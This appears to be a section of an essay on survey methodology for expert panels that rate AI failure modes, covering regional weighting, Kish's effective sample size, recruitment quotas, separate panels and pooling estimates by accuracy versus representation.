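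The team didn't weight every trait to match the list, however. Industry staff made up 36% of the list and policy researchers 16%, but the team gave each of its four professional groups 25% of the weight. This is a sensible way to stop the largest group from dominating. An organiser could also weight continents equally, but would need enough people from each.

### What 19 votes cost

When a panel has few experts from a populous region, weighting by population can give each of them many votes. In the 272-expert panel, two of the 211 experts whose region is known are African. Africa has about 18% of the world's population. If the organisers gave those two experts 18% of the weight, each would have 0.18 × 211/2 = 19 votes, and each of the other 209 would have 0.82 × 211/209 = 0.83.

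Two people's answers would then have a large effect on the result. If one of them changed an estimate from 10% to 60%, the panel's average would rise by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points under equal weights.

The statistician Leslie Kish worked out the cost of unequal weights in 1965. Kish's formula, as the blog Healthcare Economist gives it, is

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

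where *w* is each person's weight and Σ means the sum over everyone. Here the weights add up to 211, and their squares add up to 2 × 19² + 209 × 0.83², or about 864. The effective sample size is therefore 211²/864, or about 52. The panel has lost three-quarters of its effective size, and its margins of error have doubled.

The problem could be worse for individual risks, because experts rated only about a third of them on average. If 74 of the 211 experts rated a risk and only one was African, that person's rating would get the whole 18% of the weight, and the effective sample size would fall from 74 to 24.

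Compared with equal weights, the 18% weight removes the average's lean towards other regions' views but adds noise. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how differently African experts answer. Suppose the organisers want to know what a panel with the right share of Africans would say, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 27 points, as they seem to for dangerous capabilities. By my calculation, the 18% weight would bring the result closer to that panel's average only if African experts and the rest differed by more than about 19 points.

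Kish's formula covers only errors that are unrelated between experts. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* points out that Kish derived it for weights that vary for reasons other than efficiency, and that unequal weights can be efficient. That could be true here. Nobody knows the real correlations, but suppose errors correlate at 0.3 among the 209 and between the two Africans, and at only 0.1 across the two groups. Counting shared error as well, the equally weighted panel is worth about 3.3 independent experts, and giving the Africans 18% of the weight raises that to 3.9. The extra weight would help because the panel has so little independent judgement.

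A compromise is to cap the weights. With a limit of five votes each, the two African experts would have 4.7% of the weight and the effective sample size would be about 183. Battaglia and colleagues note that trimming extreme weights makes results steadier but can bring back some of the bias that the weights were meant to remove.

### Changing the panel instead

Other remedies change who takes part or what the organisers do with the answers. Nobody seems to have compared them on an AI panel, so the judgements in this table are based on reasoning rather than experiments. Legitimacy here means whether the people affected have good reason to accept the result.

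| Remedy | Accuracy | Cost | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights after the survey | Corrects modest imbalances, but noisy for tiny groups | Almost nothing | Weak if two people stand in for a continent |
| Quotas at recruitment | Add knowledge as well as votes | High | Strong if members are qualified and the rules are public |
| Separate panels, pooled afterwards | Protect minority views, but limit the exchange of reasons | Highest | Strong until organisers have to choose the pooling weights |
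| Minority rule for naming | Fills gaps in the list, but doesn't improve ratings | Low | Strong, since a majority can't block an item |
| Publishing results by group | Shows disagreement, but gives no single answer | Very low | Strong, since readers can apply their own weights |

Raising the African share of the 211-person panel to 18% by recruitment alone would take 44 more African members, for a total of 46. At the 20% completion rate that Saeri and colleagues could track, that means about 220 invitations. The organisers would also have to find people to invite, and perhaps translate the survey. The larger panel would have an effective sample size of 255, compared with 52 under weighting, and would include 44 more people who might name a failure mode. Saeri and colleagues suggest reweighted sampling for future studies.

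An organiser in a hurry can fill an African quota with people who speak fluent English and attend the same conferences as everyone else, so the quota is met but the panel gains little variety. Setting a quota for every combination of categories also requires a large panel. Five regions, four disciplines and two language groups make 40 combinations, and even three people in each would require 120 experts. It is more practical to set separate minimums for region and discipline, and then check for important combinations that are still empty. The UN applied a similar single-category rule when it limited each nationality to two members of its AI panel.

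Separate panels suit questions on which a majority might talk a minority out of a correct answer. Experts in Kenya could discuss lending apps in Swahili without 90 North Americans in the same Delphi, but the North Americans would learn nothing from them. Once the panels finish, the organisers could show each panel the others' written reasons and ask everyone to rate again. Separating panels by discipline seems less useful, because rating most failure modes requires several disciplines. A lawyer may know who is liable when an agent deletes hospital records, but an engineer is more likely to know how often it will happen.

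The minority rule brings the most benefit for the effort of these remedies. Any failure mode that even one panellist names goes forward for rating, provided the panellist describes how it happens or gives an example. The list will be longer, perhaps 150 items instead of 24, but panellists don't each have to rate every item. If 200 panellists each rate 40 items, every item gets about 53 ratings. The organisers should make sure that each item's raters include the people who know the setting, and should show everyone the reasons given by whoever named the item.

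Publishing results by group takes almost no extra work, and LEAP already does it for professions. But an "African average" from two people is mostly noise, and anyone who knows who took part may be able to guess what each person said. For groups that small, it is safer to publish the reasons and leave out the average.

### What should the panel represent?

Quotas and weights both need a target, and statistics can't supply one. An organiser might match the world's population, the people exposed to a failure, or the people with relevant expertise. The choice can matter more than anything in the raking. Suppose experts from North America and Europe put the chance of some failure at 20%, experts from Asia at 30%, and everyone else at 40%:

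| Target | North America and Europe | Asia | Everywhere else | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise, using LEAP's invitation list | 83% | 14% | 3% | 22% |
| People exposed (invented shares) | 40% | 40% | 20% | 28% |
| World population | 14% | 59% | 27% | 31% |

A target based on expertise depends on who was counted as an expert. If the list of experts relies on citations and well-known think tanks, matching the panel to it reproduces their geographic distribution. A population target avoids that problem but ignores where AI systems are used. Weighting every region of the 272-expert panel to match population would also reduce the effective sample size to about 30.

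Exposure is usually the better guide for setting quotas or weights, and it differs between failure modes. The people exposed to caste bias are mostly in South Asia or its diaspora, while those exposed to data deletion by coding agents are wherever companies have installed such agents. Exposure figures are often poor, so organisers should try two or three plausible sets of figures and see whether the ranking of failure modes changes.

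Many factual questions, though, can be answered without giving regions votes. Suppose a government wants to know how often chatbots worldwide respond badly to users who mention self-harm. Experts from each region can estimate the rate in their own region, and the organisers can average these rates, weighting each region by its number of such conversations. If the rate is 10% in a region with three-quarters of the conversations and 40% in the only other region, the worldwide rate is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 40% = 17.5%. These weights reflect where the conversations take place rather than who is on the panel, and better data can improve them.

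### Accuracy against representation

Weighting experts for accuracy can conflict with weighting them for representation. The classical model might give all the weight to two Canadians who did best on the seed questions, while a population target would give most of it to Asian experts, however they scored.

The case for accuracy is that a wrong estimate harms the people it is supposed to represent. If a panel gives a large weight to a poorly calibrated expert from the affected country and so exaggerates one failure mode, that country may spend its safety budget on the wrong problem. Hanea and colleagues argue that organisers should avoid basing unequal weights on self-ratings, peer ratings, citations or anything else except performance. By the same reasoning, organisers should avoid weighting experts by nationality, because it is not evidence of good judgement.

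One argument for representation is that seed questions drawn mostly from one country make the accuracy scores unfair. Another is that panels often make value judgements as well as factual ones. An AI researcher with excellent calibration has no special authority to decide, for example, whether a rigged election is worse than a billion-dollar fraud.

Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction about their results. They see disagreement over who is vulnerable to a risk as largely factual, so better evidence could in principle settle it. They see disagreement over who is responsible as largely about values. For instance, people differ on how much blame belongs to a company that only supplied the computing power.

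Separating forecasts from value judgements settles much of the conflict over how to weight a panel. For probabilities and quantities, organisers should aim for accuracy, and regional balance matters because it adds knowledge and reduces shared error. For deciding how bad an outcome is or who should pay to prevent it, the people affected have a claim to be heard even if they can't forecast anything. But many surveys combine the two. An expert who rates a failure mode's "severity" from 1 to 5 is making both a forecast and a value judgement, and no single set of weights can be right for both.

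### Testing a combined design

A combined design could balance the panel by region and discipline, pass every failure mode the experts name to the next stage, and apply accuracy weights only within each regional group. The organisers would fix each group's share of the final weight before seeing any estimates. An expert from Kerala would then be compared with other Indian experts on mostly Indian seed questions, not with an expert from Ohio on American ones.

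In an invented example, ten experts estimate what percentage of a chatbot's replies to a set of test questions are unsafe. The true figure is 30%. Half the questions come from region A, where failures are rarer, and half from region B. Eight of the experts are from region A. The two better-calibrated ones say 24% and the other six say 16%. Of the two experts from region B, the better-calibrated one says 34% and the other says 60%.

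| Pooling rule | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Every expert counts the same | 23.8% | 6.2 points |
| All weight to the two best scorers, both from region A | 24% | 6 points |
| Half to each region, equal weights within regions | 32.5% | 2.5 points |
| Half to each region, all weight to the better-calibrated experts within each | 29% | 1 point |
| The same, but the seed questions pick the wrong expert in region B | 42% | 12 points |

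The combined design can give the best answer or the worst, depending on whether the seed questions can identify the better expert in a small group. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time, and the other's only 60% of the time. If the organisers score each expert by counting the ranges that contain the true value, the better expert will fail to come out ahead about 8% of the time with ten regional questions and 34% of the time with three. Experts closer in skill would be even harder to tell apart.

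Accuracy weights within groups make sense only where a group has several members and at least ten seed questions of its own. Five regions would need 50 questions, although each expert would answer only ten. Smaller groups should keep equal weights. Organisers can hold back a few seed questions from every region and use them to compare the combined design with equal weighting. If the combined design does no better, equal weighting is preferable because it is easier to explain to a government that has to act on the result.
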